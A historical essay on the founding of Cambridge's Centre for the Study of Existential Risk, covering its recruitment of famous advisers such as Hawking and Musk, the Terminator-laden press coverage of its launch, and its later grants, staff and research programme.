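# Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the early publicity of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

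## How the centre was founded and why it recruited famous advisers

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012. They announced it to the press that November, nearly three years before its first postdoctoral researchers started work. In the meantime they assembled a board of eminent advisers that came to include the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The launch and the advisers' names drew press attention worldwide. Whether that attention helped or distorted the centre's work on AI depends partly on why the founders wanted famous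 advisers.

### The founders and their subject

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, told the journalist Richard Sergay that the centre defines an existential threat as any threat that might wipe out humanity. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) defined the centre's subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks that are "our fault", meaning those that arise from human technologies. Asteroids and volcanoes could also cause human extinction, but scientists already study them fairly well, and Price thought them arguably the smaller danger.

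According to the same essay, Price was about to move from Sydney to Cambridge in the summer of 2011, where he took up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy that October. At a conference in Copenhagen he shared a taxi with Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, and asked him what he was working on. Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to reduce the danger from AI, and that he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. Price already knew the idea, but he was struck to hear it from someone so firmly grounded in the software business. Tallinn's standing made him reconsider a claim he had not treated as pressing, and he later tried to produce the same effect on other people.

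Price did not share Tallinn's gloomier estimates and claimed no great expertise in AI. He argued that human intelligence, which lets humans dominate their environment, is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain can use. Technology may soon get round these limits and produce machines that control the environment better than people do, and Price saw no compelling reason to expect humanity to fare well through such a change. Even an automated furniture factory with a simple goal could do the harm if it took over resources people depend on, without being hostile or clever in a human way. Most of the centre's launch announcement was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

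Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, had written a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century* (2003), and was most worried about biotechnology. Price saw himself as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and the three agreed to set up the centre when they met there. Under Rees's influence, the programme soon covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

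Price dates the centre's existence, "at least online", to the launch of its website in June 2012. The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November in a press release about three people who had "come together to propose a new centre". At the time, Ó hÉigeartaigh managed projects at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which would help set up CSER. In a comment on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on the forum Less Wrong, he explained that the centre did not yet exist "in a practical sense" because it had founders but no employees and was still gathering seed funding.

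Not much had changed by the spring of 2014. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded that CSER's three founders all had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing his time on the centre from 30 to 80 per cent, and one Cambridge administrator worked on it for a small part of their time. In April 2015 Hebden still wrote that the centre "isn't really there", at least as a physical place. But it had a list of supporters from the beginning.

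### Borrowed reputation

Price told Hebden that the founders built the board around extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) traces the idea to a conversation in the spring of 2012, when Price remarked to Rees that some of the topics they had in mind were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and replied that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of how they sounded. From then on, the founders saw CSER as a possible "reputational counterweight" that would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable.

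This reflects a theory of how science goes wrong, which Price set out in a late 2015 essay for the online magazine Aeon and reprinted in the 2022 paper. He called the problem a reputation trap. Once a topic has a bad name, any scholar who approaches it with an open mind risks getting a bad name too. Competent people therefore keep away, and nobody respectable examines the evidence. Outsiders then take the lack of respectable work as confirmation that there was nothing to examine.

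Price's example was cold fusion, two chemists' 1989 claim to have produced nuclear reactions near room temperature. Other laboratories failed to repeat the result. Price argued that scientists have since ignored newer experiments because they "know" from the old failures that the field is pseudoscience. This reasoning is circular, but the field's bad reputation makes that hard to notice.

Price accepted that such traps are usually useful because they spare scientists from chasing every odd idea. He objected to them where one mistake would be far worse than the other: investigating a false alarm wastes some time and money, whereas dismissing a real danger could lead to an enormous loss. Price (2023) put this as a slogan in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He gave no formula, but the reasoning is based on expected loss. If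 an inquiry costs *c* and would avert a loss *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The probability must therefore exceed *c*/*L*, which shrinks as *L* grows. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from species-threatening AI.

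Famous advisers might break the circle because somebody has to take up the disreputable subject first, and people with secure reputations risk the least by doing so. Once Hawking has put his name to a topic, a young researcher risks less by working on it.

Price set out the main elements of this theory early, although most of it appeared in print after the event, which might suggest that he revised his account of his motives. In the 2012 press release he warned that risks could stay outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons", and hoped that Cambridge would lend them "academic respectability". Two months later, he wrote in the New York Times of the subject's "image problems".

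Price's own example shows a weakness in the argument. In 2015 he was impressed by reports about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold-fusion reactor. Rossi later sued his financial backers and settled out of court. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm in 2017, and he concedes that neither the legal papers nor the demonstration inspired much confidence. He still thinks the field deserves study. But the episode shows that a bad reputation is sometimes earned, and that a counterweight to bad reputations will help poor ideas as well as good ones. The low bar doesn't separate them, since anyone can clear it by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price saw this problem. In his 2015 essay he asked how science could loosen the traps without "opening the floodgates", and he was not sure that it could.

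CSER planned to use prestige to win a hearing for neglected risks, and then to use research to help determine which of them needed attention and which scientists could safely leave alone. But it had no researchers of its own until September 2015, so for its first three years it could make a subject more respectable but had little means of testing whether the subject deserved it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also told Beckstead that CSER needed influential people because it had to be a "powerful" organisation, academically and politically, for its research to affect policy. Expanding its networks and advisory boards was its second priority at the time, after raising money for research. Beckstead, who worked at FHI and warned readers of his possible bias, asked whether the centre had to get going to keep "all the cool people" attached to it. Ó hÉigeartaigh said yes, but added that they knew it would take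 time.

### Who joined, and when

The November 2012 release announced that luminaries in science, policy, law, risk and computing were signing up as advisers, but did not name them. Hawking is the first whose arrival has a firm date. Vice reported it on his 71st birthday, 8 January 2013, when the venture was still called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. After his death, CSER thanked him in its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018) for helping to establish the centre "between 2011 and 2015". The 2011 date is probably too early, as Price places the earliest plans in spring 2012. By about August 2013 the board also included the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

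An undated notice from CSER welcomed two more members, the moral philosopher Peter Singer and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook. Coefficient Giving's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science* (2014), an interview summary dated 28 February 2014, identifies Russell as a board member, so Singer had probably joined by then too. Unlike Hawking, Russell brought expertise in AI as well as a famous name. None of the three founders was an AI researcher, and the notice gave Russell the specific task of guiding the centre's research team in its work on safe paths to advanced AI.

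CSER did not date its welcome to Musk either, so the date he joined can only be estimated. He was an adviser by 1 September 2014, when a University of Auckland blog post, *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots*, listed him as one. CSER's welcome mentions that he had already spoken about the risks of advanced AI. He did so in a well-reported television interview in mid-June 2014, which Payne (2014) described on a robotics site in *Elon Musk is worried that AI research could produce a real-life Terminator*. This suggests that he joined after the interview, but he may have made similar remarks before it, so he could have joined earlier.

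Two later CSER notices point to slightly different dates for Musk's joining. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), published on 5 August, calls Bostrom a board member but describes Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX, which suggests that Musk had not yet joined. At the end of October, CSER wrote that he had joined "several months ago", which fits June or July better than late August. The evidence doesn't date his joining more precisely than the summer of 2014.

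### What Hawking and Musk did as advisers

Hawking's most visible contribution on AI was a newspaper article. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Independent on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a new Johnny Depp film as an occasion to warn against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. The other two authors were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics there. The four discussed autonomous weapons in the near term, then economic upheaval, and finally machines that might repeatedly improve their own design. They argued that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity's attitude to that of people who, on learning that a superior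 alien civilisation will land in a few decades, promise only to leave the lights on.

The article also criticised the lack of serious research on these questions outside a handful of non-profit institutes. It named four, with CSER first. All four authors except Wilczek sat on CSER's advisory board. The Independent's notes on the authors listed their university posts, books and prizes, but not their roles at CSER. CSER promoted the article as the work of its advisers, and on 6 May the philosophy faculty of the University of Cambridge (2014) did the same.

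Hawking, the most famous of the four authors, then received most of the credit. The newspaper's headline named only him, and the Future of Humanity Institute attributed the whole argument to him in its own notice. His prestige brought the argument to a mass readership, but it also obscured Russell, the only computer scientist among the four and the one best qualified to defend it.

Musk, by contrast, made his remarks elsewhere, and CSER republished them. In its August 2014 notice, CSER repeated his remark that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which he had made while recommending Bostrom's book on the subject. It added that media outlets covering the remark had named CSER and FHI as two of the few research centres in the field. In October CSER quoted at length from a talk at MIT in which Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and compared developing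 it to "summoning the demon". The centre added some background on Musk's earlier remarks and investments but did not assess whether he was right.

Neither Hawking nor Musk appears in these records as a researcher or manager. Beckstead's list of the people working on CSER in April 2014 includes no advisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited "founders and advisors" jointly with consulting policymakers and holding workshops, but did not say which of them did what. CSER thanked Hawking for his support and his continued service on the board, but did not describe what either involved. Musk's only documented material contribution was money, which reached CSER indirectly as part of a joint grant with FHI that the University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Popular accounts blurred the difference between advising the centre and doing its work. A Scientific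 American profile, which the centre reposted as *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, grouped Hawking with Price and Tallinn among the great minds who "contribute to the endeavor".

Musk is no longer on the board. In January 2025, CSER's team page listed fifteen board members and a secretary, including Rees and Tallinn but not Musk, Singer, Russell, Tegmark or Bostrom. CSER does not seem to have announced when or why Musk left. Its account of its own history, *About us*, mentions Hawking as one of its early advisers but does not mention Musk.

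## What the newspapers and broadcasters reported

The press began writing about CSER in November 2012, before the centre had announced either Hawking or Musk as an adviser. Many of the first stories were about killer robots, and these usually mentioned the Terminator films. The University of Cambridge's press release, which prompted most of this coverage, did not mention robots.

### From press release to robot uprising

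The release, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opened with I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker who predicted in 1965 that people would soon build an "ultra-intelligent machine". Good thought this would be humanity's last invention, because it would set off an "intelligence explosion" in which machines produced ever more capable machines. About twelve of the release's twenty paragraphs dealt with AI. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change shared one sentence of the main text, which listed AI last ("and even artificial intelligence").

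The emphasis on AI therefore came from Cambridge. The university also introduced a little of the science fiction by mentioning that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the release described a different kind of danger from the one in the Terminator films. Price compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control the environment to suit themselves, without any hostility to gorillas.

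Price also talked to reporters. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press story, quoted several of his remarks that are not in the release. He said that AI "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", but that nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, so "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". He feared "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Hui used HAL, the computer in Kubrick's film, as a fictional comparison.

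The BBC ran its version under the headline *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture of the Terminator. It reported that "the scientists" said dismissing concerns of "a potential robot uprising" would be dangerous. Price had mentioned neither robots nor an uprising in the sentence Hui quoted. The BBC credited its quotations from Price to another agency, AFP, but their wording matches Hui's, so it is uncertain exactly how they reached the BBC. The BBC's list of the dangers that CSER would study also matches the one on the centre's website, except that it omits the first item, "progress in AI", so the article presented AI to its readers only as the robot uprising. Further down, the BBC printed Price's remark about machines that are not malicious, which contradicts the caption under the picture, "In The Terminator, the machines start to turn on the humans".

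The Register, a technology site with a tabloid style, ran the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES", as reproduced in that week's Less Wrong post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. The headline combined Price's reference to a "Pandora's box" moment in the release with *Rise of the Machines*, the subtitle of the third Terminator film. The article's first sentence described Good's ultra-intelligent machines as "like the Terminator or HAL".

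HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* went further and announced an investigation into "killer robots overthrowing human civilisation". It then quoted the centre's website at length, including the full list of risks. At the end it connected the centre with Human Rights Watch, which had just called for a ban on "killer robots". That campaign was about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, which need not be especially intelligent. The technology journalist Wendy Grossman distinguished between the two subjects in *Robot wars* (2012), in her column net.wars. She thought the real threat was the weapons, not superhuman intelligence. The campaign's timing probably helped to make "killer robots" the natural phrase for both.

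Two headlines dropped the qualification from Tallinn's comparison of AI accidents with cancer and heart disease. In the release, Price attributed the comparison to Tallinn's "pessimistic moments". According to a list of headlines on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, The Register's was "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The games magazine The Escapist, citing The Register, asked in its headline "What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?" and answered "Probably Robots", though its article still said that Tallinn only "sometimes" felt this way.

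Other outlets copied in the same way. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) relied on the BBC and added the phrase "Terminator style". In India, Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) repeated a Daily Mail report. Complex's *New Cambridge research center aims to save us from robopocalypse* (2012) attributed the gorilla comparison to an interview Price had given to The Register, although it came from the release. Even papers that used the agency's sober text added pictures of robots. Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012), in The Independent, showed a Toyota robot playing the violin, and Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), published in the Philippines, used a photograph of a German research robot.

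The contributor to Practical Ethics who collected the headlines found the coverage unsurprising. The contrast between "staid old Cambridge" and wild future threats makes a good story, whether or not readers find it silly. Journalists illustrate it with familiar images, even when the researchers have clearly explained that the danger is of another kind, and each outlet that copies the story distorts it a little more. The contributor worried about a "silliness heuristic", the habit of dismissing a claim because it resembles claims one has already dismissed. A picture of the Terminator encourages readers to dismiss the argument before they have read it. CSER's founders wanted to make their subject respectable, and this kind of attention could make that harder.

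### How common the film references were

The only count of these references comes from a Less Wrong reader, who went through the 16 news stories in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* and posted the totals in the comments. Eight stories had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in their text. Only one, from New Scientist, had neither a Terminator picture nor any mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger. The reader added that some stories had only the picture and others only the mention. These figures imply that between 12 and 15 of the 16 stories had a Terminator picture, mentioned the films, or both.

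These figures are rough. The post's author chose "a small selection" of stories when Google News showed 119 sources, and may have noticed the sillier ones first. One person counted the references without stated rules, and nobody checked the count. A passing mention also counted the same as a whole story about killer robots. Rees's article for the Guardian, for example, had the Terminator only in its header, which he may well not have written, above a short and clear account of several risks. The percentages support the conclusion that Terminator references were very common in the launch coverage, but they can't show how much of the coverage was misleading.

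New Scientist's story did not refer to the films. In *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) mentioned "robots that escape our control" alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. CSER later put the opening of his article on its website.

In the same thread, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER had carried out a "deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign" over the previous week, and that he believed it was now finished. He was still at FHI and was in contact with CSER, but had no official role there. Price's interviews are consistent with a planned campaign. However, nothing suggests that the founders wanted the coverage to feature robots. Ó hÉigeartaigh called a Sunday Times article "a bit unfortunate" and said that its more controversial statements were the journalist's own. He still thought it was good that the term "existential risk"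 was getting out.

The post said that FHI and the Singularity Institute, an older AI safety group in California, did not often get this kind of attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed this to CSER having "some big names involved" and good support in Cambridge. The names in the news that week were Rees, Price and Tallinn.

### Hawking, the doomsday list and the A-Team

Five days after the launch, Grossman read the centre's list of advisers. She recognised Bostrom and Hermann Hauser, a founder of the computer company Acorn, and wrote that the others were less familiar to her. She would have recognised Hawking, so he was almost certainly not on the list. Yet she was already complaining that everyone was concentrating on "KILLER ROBOTS" out of all the threats the project named. A radio discussion she had joined that Wednesday had also concentrated on them, although she considered synthetic biology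 a much more immediate danger.

Neither Hawking nor Musk can therefore have caused the robot coverage. They may have prolonged it, and three later rounds of stories suggest how. The first followed the news in January 2013 that Hawking had joined. The second followed a speech by Rees that September. The third was a long magazine feature, The Guardian's *The scientific A-Team saving the world from killer viruses, rogue AI* (2014). The table compares one story from each round with the BBC's report of the launch.

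| Date | Outlet and headline | Risks named | Advisers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | BBC, "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied" | Robot uprising, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology, climate change | None |
| January 2013 | Vice, "Stephen Hawking versus the robot apocalypse" | AI, extreme climate change, biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology | Hawking |
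| September 2013 | The Independent, "Stephen Hawking's on the team - but why no Bruce Willis?" | Cyber attacks, bioterrorism, food shortages, pandemics, malign computers, runaway climate change | Hawking, Robert May, Partha Dasgupta, George Church |
| August 2014 | The Guardian, "The scientific A-Team saving the world from killer viruses, rogue AI…" | Engineered viruses, climate engineering, new manufacturing methods, AI | Dasgupta |

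In January 2013 Hawking's arrival at the centre gave editors a reason to run the robot story again. Vice listed five kinds of risk but said that he would be devoting some of his "brain-space to preventing the robot apocalypse". Grist, an environmental magazine, first mentioned its earlier item about the think tank and killer robots, then wondered whether Hawking would work on "killbots". Washingtonian's *Professors and Ministers of Technology Defend Us!…from Killer Robots*, by a writer with a professional interest in military drones, presumed that the project's purpose was to defend people from "killer drones". None of the three quoted Hawking on AI. They probably would not have covered the centre again that month without him, so he did prolong the coverage, but only because he was famous.

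The coverage changed in September, when Rees gave the closing speech at the British Science Festival in Newcastle. He said that he and his colleagues hoped to compile "a more complete register" of existential risks, which the newspapers called a "doomsday list". The Independent included hostile computers among six scenarios and gave them a single sentence. *Britain's academics to produce 'doomsday list' of catastrophic events* (2013) mentioned cyber attacks and engineered viruses before computers. Mcdermott (2013) also began his list of dangers with cyber attacks, although his headline, *Killer robots and crippling cyber attacks*, put robots first.

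Rees's speech covered a much wider range of subjects than the launch release had. Most reporters followed his speech and gave AI less space. This suggests that the centre had some control over which risks the papers covered, if not over the headlines. The comparison is loose, though, because a speech at a science festival and the launch of a new institute are different occasions.

By then, Hawking had become the selling point. Rees gave the speech, but The Independent and Mcdermott both had Hawking's name in their headlines. IBTimes UK's *Increasing reliance on technology could be catastrophic, group of academics say* listed him as a member alongside the three founders. These stories would probably have appeared without him, since Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, was warning of catastrophe at a national festival.

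In 2012 journalists used films to illustrate the danger, but from 2013 they more often used them to portray the scientists. The Independent asked for Bruce Willis, who saves the Earth from an asteroid in *Armageddon*, and Mcdermott called the group "an improbable group of superheroes". These comparisons were more flattering to the centre than the image of a red-eyed robot, and they owed something to its eminent advisers. Some reporters also drew the conclusion the founders had hoped for when they recruited those advisers. In *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, a 2014 feature for the South China Morning Post, Whitehead counted 26 supporters and took their calibre as "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken".

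### How the Guardian feature came about

The Guardian's feature appeared in its Weekend magazine. According to its standfirst, CSER's founders did not look like the superheroes of *Guardians of the Galaxy*, a film then in cinemas, but "may be all that stands between us and global catastrophe". The writer interviewed Rees, Price, Tallinn and the economist Partha Dasgupta, one of the advisers. The photographer, Tonks, recalled in *Guardian Weekend Mag Trinity College* that he wanted to place a technological subject in a traditional setting. He took his pictures in the college gardens and Rees's office.

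Ó hÉigeartaigh, by now working for CSER, had helped with the piece but was uneasy about the result, as he explained in the comments on *[LINK] Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI*, another Less Wrong post. He had advised the journalist to concentrate on the high-profile names. The journalist was conscientious and had asked for background reading, but found the ideas hard to follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the interviews came out better than he had expected, but he complained about a set of "catastrophic scenarios" that the newspaper had asked him to supply.

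Ó hÉigeartaigh circulated his text to colleagues at CSER and FHI before sending it, and by his account it was "distinctly less sensational" than what appeared. One scenario concerned geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had hidden would return very fast. He had written that the scientific consensus was against using the technique without thorough study and wider public involvement, but that pressure to use it might grow as the climate worsened. The published version left out that qualification. His example of a modified virus had also been milder than the published one.

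He had tried to prevent this by asking the journalist to make clear that the scenarios were worst cases worth studying, not likely events, and that each might have, say, a 1 per cent chance of happening. Like Price, he made a comparison with flying, arguing that no passenger would accept a 1 per cent chance of a crash and that society should not accept those odds of a catastrophe. Without the number, the scenarios read like predictions of doom. He said the newspaper had "sort-of-addressed" the point, "but not really".

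The headline's "paperclip apocalypse" came from a conversation, not from Ó hÉigeartaigh's text. He was trying to explain why people could not simply outsmart a machine cleverer than themselves, and after some struggle he mentioned the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. Researchers use it as a toy example of how a harmless-sounding goal can end in disaster if a very capable system pursues it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not expected anyone to treat it as a literal fear. He thought it looked "very silly" in print, and "possibly deliberately so".

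This is one participant's account, and the journalist might tell it differently. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had little reason to exaggerate, because he also accepted some of the blame. He said dealing with well-informed science writers had left him unprepared for a reporter who was new to the subject. He also confirmed that the editing had kept the basic premises of his scenarios.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was inclined to let the article "quietly slip away", and asked the forum whether it had done more good than harm. Most of those who replied thought it had done good. One had found earlier articles to be "about 30% Terminator references" and called this the least sensational coverage he had seen from an outsider. Another thought the journalist's open confusion helped, because he stood in for readers who were also new to the ideas. A third liked that the article made the work sound high-status. The people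 who replied already cared about existential risk, and were comparing the article with a very low standard. Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked a couple of friends who did not know the field what they had taken from it, and their impression was more favourable than he had feared.

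## What followed in money, staff and research

When the Guardian's feature appeared in August 2014, CSER still had no researchers and very little money. Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone through its finances with Beckstead that April, 17 months after the launch. Tallinn had given £60,000 in seed money, and the centre had spent some of it on part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, a little administrative help, the website, travel and workshops. Another £24,000 paid for his extra hours and his move to Cambridge. A donor had committed £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but CSER needed another £20,000 a year to employ one postdoctoral researcher.

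None of the early donors whose names are known was a famous adviser. In an undated notice, CSER thanked Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz for adding to Tallinn's money. Wage worked in finance and gave to causes he had researched. Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had already worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. The two donors' gifts may account for the £24,000. CSER planned to spend them on lectures, grant applications and media outreach, among other things.

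The founders had hoped for far more. In January 2013, the month Vice reported that Hawking had joined, CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta were to lead it. The bid passed two rounds and failed in the last, although CSER said it had ranked highly. Beckstead's notes suggest that it was worth about £5 million, enough for a full-time director and eight or nine postdocs. A smaller application to a British research council failed around the same time. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

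Price wanted eminent supporters in order to overcome this kind of obstacle. They may have helped the bid get as far as it did, but it still failed. Cambridge did not make up the shortfall. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people had a "misconception" that when a centre has famous supporters, "the University just gives you money".

The attention may have brought CSER useful contacts before it brought money. According to Hebden, the German government's scientific attaché approached the centre in October 2013, a month after newspapers reported Rees's "doomsday list". The two sides held a meeting on existential risk in September 2014, with CSER's advisers attending. The timing suggests that the attaché had read about the centre, though Hebden did not say so.

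### The grants of 2014 and 2015

CSER's finances improved from late summer 2014. In the comments on *[LINK] Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre appeared to have won its first foundation grant, from a funder he did not name, and was finishing an application for considerably more. About a year later, he listed four grants in his *Curriculum Vitae*. The table also includes the Leverhulme Trust's grant of December 2015, which paid for a separate centre.

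| Project | Amount | Source of the money | Known part played by advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks | £1.8 million | Templeton World Charity Foundation | None |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several funders, names unknown | Dasgupta helped to lead one strand |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | Unknown | None |
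| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy | £1 million, jointly with Oxford | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through the Future of Life Institute | Musk gave most of the competition's money; Bostrom led the bid |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million, for a separate centre | Leverhulme Trust | Russell and Bostrom led branches; Hawking supplied a quotation |

The first foundation grant probably went towards the £0.8 million project, since CSER recruited for that project first. Hawking and Musk have no known connection with it.

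The Templeton grant ran from October 2015 to September 2018. In the project summary in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the applicants wrote that "many distinguished scientists are now concerned" about new technologies. CSER was therefore using scientists' standing to argue for money, much as Price had intended. But the applicants named none of these scientists, and they also argued that the risks had received little serious study. The summary does not show which argument persuaded the foundation.

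Musk's money came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn, Tegmark and others founded in Massachusetts in 2014. In January 2015 FLI held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, which CSER says it helped to organise. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn alone paid for the conference, and one of its main results was Musk's announcement of a $10 million donation for AI safety research.

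FLI offered $6 million of this in an open competition. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, judged that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. In late June a review panel awarded about $7.1 million to 37 projects. The joint bid from FHI and CSER received the largest award, $1.5 million (about £1 million). Musk, who advised CSER, had supplied roughly five-sixths of the money available, but the centre won its funding through the competition rather than receiving it directly from him.

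Many of the people involved knew one another, however. Tegmark, FLI's president, was a CSER adviser, as were Musk and Bostrom, and Tallinn had helped to found both organisations. Nothing suggests that these ties swayed the panel. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the meeting, thought the panel had consistently judged the proposals on quality. As a co-funder it had an interest in saying so, but it criticised FLI on other points, such as overestimating how many very strong proposals had come in.

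It is not clear how Oxford and Cambridge shared the £1 million. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) says only that the two centres would receive it "together". FLI listed the whole sum under Bostrom at Oxford, while Ó hÉigeartaigh included it among his own grants as a joint project. The results suggest that Oxford did most of the work. Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) lists three papers by FHI researchers and two workshops, both in Oxford, and credits Cambridge only with work on setting up the Leverhulme centre. CSER planned to hire an AI policy researcher in spring 2016, but that summer it said only that it might recruit one.

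The Leverhulme grant was ten times as large and would last ten years. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER developed the proposal with the Cambridge humanities centre that housed it, but the new institute would be separate. The University of Cambridge (2015) presented the institute as a response to the trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking". Its remit was wider than CSER's and included nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. Price became its director, and it was to have branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Berkeley under Russell and at Imperial College London.

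Hawking's documented part was a statement in the press release that human-level AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". The university published the release after the trust had made its decision. His earlier warnings could have made the trustees more receptive, but Russell and Bostrom could offer something more definite because they could run research programmes.

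### The team and its subjects

Ó hÉigeartaigh began recruiting in spring 2015. In his advertisement for up to four postdocs, he described three projects that were ready to start: the ethics of extreme risks, methods for spotting them early, and responsible innovation. None was specifically about AI, although he also invited applicants to propose their own projects.

*New positions and recent hires* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reported three appointments at the centre. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, started in September 2015. Yang Liu followed in October to study problems in decision theory that bear on advanced AI. Bonnie Wintle, who joined in February 2016, specialised in "horizon-scanning", the systematic search for early signs of new risks. Most of the other early researchers started around the middle of 2016.

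The first three researchers appointed were apparently new to existential risk, which fits Price's theory about eminent supporters and young scholars. But CSER was also offering salaried posts at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had looked for candidates through the advisers' contacts and by writing to university departments, specialist centres and individual authors. He estimated that the ten strongest applicants came about equally from the existential risk community, ordinary academic advertising and his approaches to specialists elsewhere, and did not mention press coverage as a source.

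CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that summer, is the clearest account of the new team's work. The table sorts three things by main subject: the researchers he named, the centre's current projects, and its additional priorities for the coming year. It includes one researcher due to start in September but leaves out Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

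| Main subject | Researchers | Current projects | Additional priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Biology | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment and climate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General risk, ethics, law and methods | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The categories are rough, because general work on risk can apply to AI and one researcher can work on several subjects. Still, most of the 2012 press release concerned AI, but only one of the first eight researchers worked mainly on it. The others included experts on population ethics and disaster law, which people who knew CSER from the robot headlines may not have expected.

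The founders had not necessarily lost interest in AI, since much of that work was moving to the Leverhulme centre, which planned to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge and with which CSER expected to collaborate. Setting up the new centre also took much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time in 2016 and 2017. In the update, he also attributed the "heavy philosophy and social science component" of the first grants partly to CSER's "initial reputational resources". He probably meant the standing of philosophers such as Price, rather than Hawking's fame. If so, reputation helped bring in money, but it steered the centre towards its leaders' own disciplines.

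CSER could not use most of the grants to hire the managers and administrators it badly needed. Without new funding, the centre would have had to close in September 2018.

CSER had published one paper on horizon-scanning by summer 2016, but its researchers completed most of their first papers during 2017 and then sent them to journals. Ó hÉigeartaigh regarded 2018, more than five years after the launch, as the first year that gave a fair idea of the centre's normal output.

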